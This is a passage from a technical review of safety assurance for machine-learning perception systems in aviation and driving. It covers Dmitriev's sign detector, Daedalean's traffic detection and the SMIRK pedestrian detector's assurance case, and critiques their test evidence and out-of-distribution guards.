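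Dmitriev and colleagues list 11 development and verification objectives for DAL D. They addressed eight and left out three that conventional methods can meet, such as loading the software onto the aircraft's computer. DAL D does not require structural coverage or checks of low-level requirements, the objectives that are hardest to meet with neural networks. The result is useful for low-risk functions, but it does not show how to meet those harder objectives.

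The test evidence is limited. The synthetic images came from a flight simulator and showed four US airports. The team divided them at random into training and test sets, so the same airports probably appear in both. The 50 or so real images came from online videos of aircraft taxiing. The network found more than 99% of signs in the combined test set. But if each real image shows one sign, even a perfect result on 50 of them would support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 6%, which is not quite enough to demonstrate the 95% requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the concept, not to test exhaustively.

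The developers examined the network's failures on the test set, corrected the data and retrained the network several times. The final score is therefore not an independent measurement.

To test how the network handled unknown objects, the team used images of text on things that are not signs, where the correct output is no box. This is sensible because lettering on a van could easily resemble a sign. But the same group of tests also included signs in darkness or poor visibility. The network passed those tests if it either found the sign or returned nothing, so a detector that never returned a box would pass every test in the group.

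For DAL C and above, Dmitriev and colleagues name structural coverage and low-level requirements as the main gaps. They suggest four ways to compensate:

- Run dissimilar networks in parallel, so that each needs only DAL D.
- Measure how many of the network's neurons the tests activate, in place of code coverage.
- Test the system in many simulated taxiing scenarios, chosen by a statistical method.
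- Record each neuron's range on normal images and flag values outside that range in operation.

The team later chose the first option for a DAL C version of the classifier, using two dissimilar networks. This approach is established for conventional equipment, but two networks trained on similar images may make the same mistake, such as reading the lettering on a van. Using two networks may also conflict with EASA's current guidance, which does not let developers lower the assurance level of an item inside a learned component. That would depend largely on whether EASA treated the two networks as one component or two.

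### Daedalean's traffic detection

Daedalean, a Swiss company founded in 2016, develops cameras and software that look for other aircraft. It worked with EASA on two research projects. The first introduced the W-shaped process, and the second, which ended in May 2021, used traffic detection as its example. The report on the second project is by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. Its argument that a network will work on new images has roughly five steps:

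1. Developers use the requirements to identify the distribution of images expected in service, and collect data to match.
2. They train the network and measure the chosen version on separate test data. This supports a guarantee about new images from the same distribution.
3. They show that the network still performs as well after conversion for the aircraft's hardware.
4. In flight, a runtime monitor checks that the images still fit the expected distribution.
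5. Tracking software combines detections over time, and the safety assessment takes account of the errors that remain.

This order suits the evidence because each step covers something the previous one assumes. When an unknown object appears, safety depends on the fourth step. Cima and colleagues call a fit with the expected distribution "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. If a balloon does not fit, the measured error rate no longer applies, and the monitor must detect the mismatch. If the monitor classifies the balloon as normal, the system continues as though the guarantee still held.

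The product based on this work has a version for aeroplanes, PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the US manufacturer Avidyne, and one for helicopters, Ailumina Vista. According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, PilotEye also looks for birds, gliders and parachutes. This range of targets comes closer to covering "anything airborne" than a list of aircraft types would.

In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's chief executive at the time, told Scerri (2025) that the company collects data by flying its own aircraft and helicopter over deserts, mountains and other terrain in Europe and the US. Unlike a simulator, these flights can record objects that nobody planned to include. Daedalean verifies the trained network on a separate data set and then locks it so that it cannot change in flight. The system combines the camera's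 detections with position broadcasts from other aircraft.

Daedalean's planned approval date has slipped repeatedly. The company applied in December 2021 and at first planned DAL C certification for 2023, followed by a DAL B system for emergency landings in 2024. AIN's *Daedalean Building Blocks Toward AI Powered Autonomy* (2024) gave the target for PilotEye as the end of 2024 or early 2025. By June 2025, the target was the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025). By then, the FAA and EASA had completed two of their four planned audits. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reported that EASA might first approve a system that warns of runway overruns, and then one that detects traffic.

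Destinus (2026), a European defence company, announced on 5 January that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs, or about $225 million. It plans to continue Daedalean's civil work, but it also wants to use the technology in interceptors and cruise missiles, and it has put Gouverneur in charge of its military programmes.

The announcement calls Daedalean's technology "certified" without naming an approved product or the regulator that approved it. In October 2025, AOPA had described PilotEye as still in certification. It is unclear whether either regulator has approved it since, so the word "certified" in the company's announcement should not count as evidence of approval.

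### How SMIRK works

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the code, data and complete assurance case for SMIRK, a pedestrian detector. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and the team tells readers never to use it in a real vehicle.

They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety case, the requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. Together the stages require 34 documents, and each stage adds a part of the argument.

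In SMIRK, when the radar shows that the car will hit something in less than four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it draws a box, an out-of-distribution guard checks whether the contents look like the training data. Simple rules then check whether the result is physically plausible. If both checks pass, the car brakes.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The system could miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for nothing, which can also be fatal, for instance if another car is close behind, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. Their safety requirements, one for each hazard, are that the detector must find pedestrians and must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data.

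The operational design domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 kilometres an hour, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

The team split the simulator's human figures and simple shapes among three data sets, so that no figure or shape appeared in more than one.

| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
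| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This is a much harder test than a random split, because every figure in the verification set is new to the detector. Engineers who had not worked on the detector ran the verification.

The guard is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image, similar to one researchers have used to find debris on runways. It rejects a box if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. The team first gave it the whole camera image, but the background overwhelmed any difference caused by the object. They now give it only the contents of the box, stretched to a standard shape. They switch it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable. Once it rejects an object, it also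 rejects that object in every later image.

### One claim from the SMIRK case

The second safety requirement leads to a claim that the assurance case labels G2.3. Its place in the argument is as follows:

- **Claim:** the pedestrian detector rejects input that does not resemble the training data, and so avoids braking for nothing.
- **What it supports:** the larger claim that the detector meets the safety requirements assigned to it.
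- **Context:** the three data sets and the trained network.
- **Evidence:** the guard.

The existence of a guard does not show that it works. The results on whether it works appear elsewhere in the case, under a claim about verification. The table gives the main results for pedestrians and shapes within 80 metres, except in the third row, where the range is 50 metres.

| Verification result | Detector alone | With the guard | Limit |
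|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians (images) | 210 | 2,972 | – |
| Miss rate within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |
| Groups of five consecutive images with at least two misses | 0.13% | 2.3% | 3% |

Without the guard, the detector exceeds the limit on false positives. The guard reduces them from 330 to 23 and lets no cube or pyramid through. The remaining 23 are badly placed boxes on people, 21 of them within 50 metres, and braking for a person would be correct anyway.

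The team also tested the whole system in simulated drives. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with a shape in the car's path. It braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, but still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which had barely slowed from 16 metres a second when they collided.

### Where the argument is weakest

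To accept claim G2.3, a reviewer has to believe that the guard will reject unfamiliar objects in general, or that the ones it accepts are rare enough. The evidence for the first belief consists of five shapes, four of which were new types of object. The fifth, the cylinder, was in the training data as an example of something to ignore, and the team found that including it was essential for the detector to tell shapes from people.

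If these four objects were a random sample of the types a car might meet, and the guard wrongly accepted a fraction p of those types, the chance that it would reject all four is (1 − p)⁴. This chance is 5% when p = 0.53, so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the guard accepts fewer than about 53% of new types. Even this bound is optimistic, because the four are not a random sample. A scarecrow or a deer standing side-on to the road looks more like a person than a cube does.

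There is no evidence for the second belief either. The operational design domain excludes other objects, and in a simulator nothing appears unless someone adds it. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this severely limits the variety of their negative examples, and they call it an open question how to specify such examples for synthetic data.

The guard also has the opposite and more serious problem of rejecting people. It added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of them (92%), the child for 203 and the woman in business clothes for 13. Presumably he looks least like the three adults in the training data.

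The published counts imply that SMIRK, with its guard, misses the construction worker in 8% to 9% of images within 50 metres. This is above the 7% limit, although the average miss rate over all three figures is well below it. SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians whatever they look like. After a separate check on children, whom they considered the most difficult group, Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. However, the miss rate for children within 50 metres was only 0.81%.

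A rejection also has severe consequences, because SMIRK then leaves the braking to the driver. If the guard rejects a pedestrian in the first image, it keeps rejecting that person, and SMIRK never brakes for them. An air taxi that looks for people on a landing pad would instead need to treat anything it does not recognise as a reason not to land, since it can usually hover or climb away.

### Whether an assurance case only justifies what exists

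One objection to assurance cases is that a team can write the claims to fit a system it has already built. The SMIRK case gives this objection some support. The project's partners had worked on guards of this kind since 2018, before they wrote the requirement that SMIRK's guard satisfies. That requirement is to reject whatever does not resemble the training data, which is what an autoencoder does. Road safety instead requires that the car not brake for things that are not people. If the guard rejects a construction worker who looks unfamiliar, it fails by the road-safety standard but arguably still meets the written requirement.

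The 93% accuracy target came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team confirmed that it was feasible before adopting it. They also built prototypes before applying AMLAS, which they say sped up the later safety work. It may well have, but prototyping first also makes it harder to tell whether the team designed the system to meet the requirements or chose requirements to fit the system.

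A written argument gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) wrote one for their own system, which identifies lights connected to an aircraft computer from their electrical properties. They used the Overarching Properties, an FAA-supported framework that requires developers to argue that the intended behaviour is right, that the system behaves as intended, and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. Writing the argument helped them find several "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, in their machine-learning technology.

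SMIRK's safety case can also be checked by its readers. The team published results for each pedestrian group, so anyone can work out the miss rate for the construction worker. Readers can also find a mismatch between a requirement and the results table. The requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector misses a pedestrian in at most one image. This allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the table gives the limit as 3%. With the guard, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, which meets the table's limit but not the requirement's.

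The reply is therefore stronger, but only if someone outside the project looks for faults in the case. Independent verification did not remove the mismatch. Concerns about legal liability can also hinder this scrutiny. Borg and colleagues found that companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest responsibility, so the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. The public seldom sees the full safety evidence for a commercial product such as PilotEye, and the search for defeaters falls mainly to the regulators who audit it.
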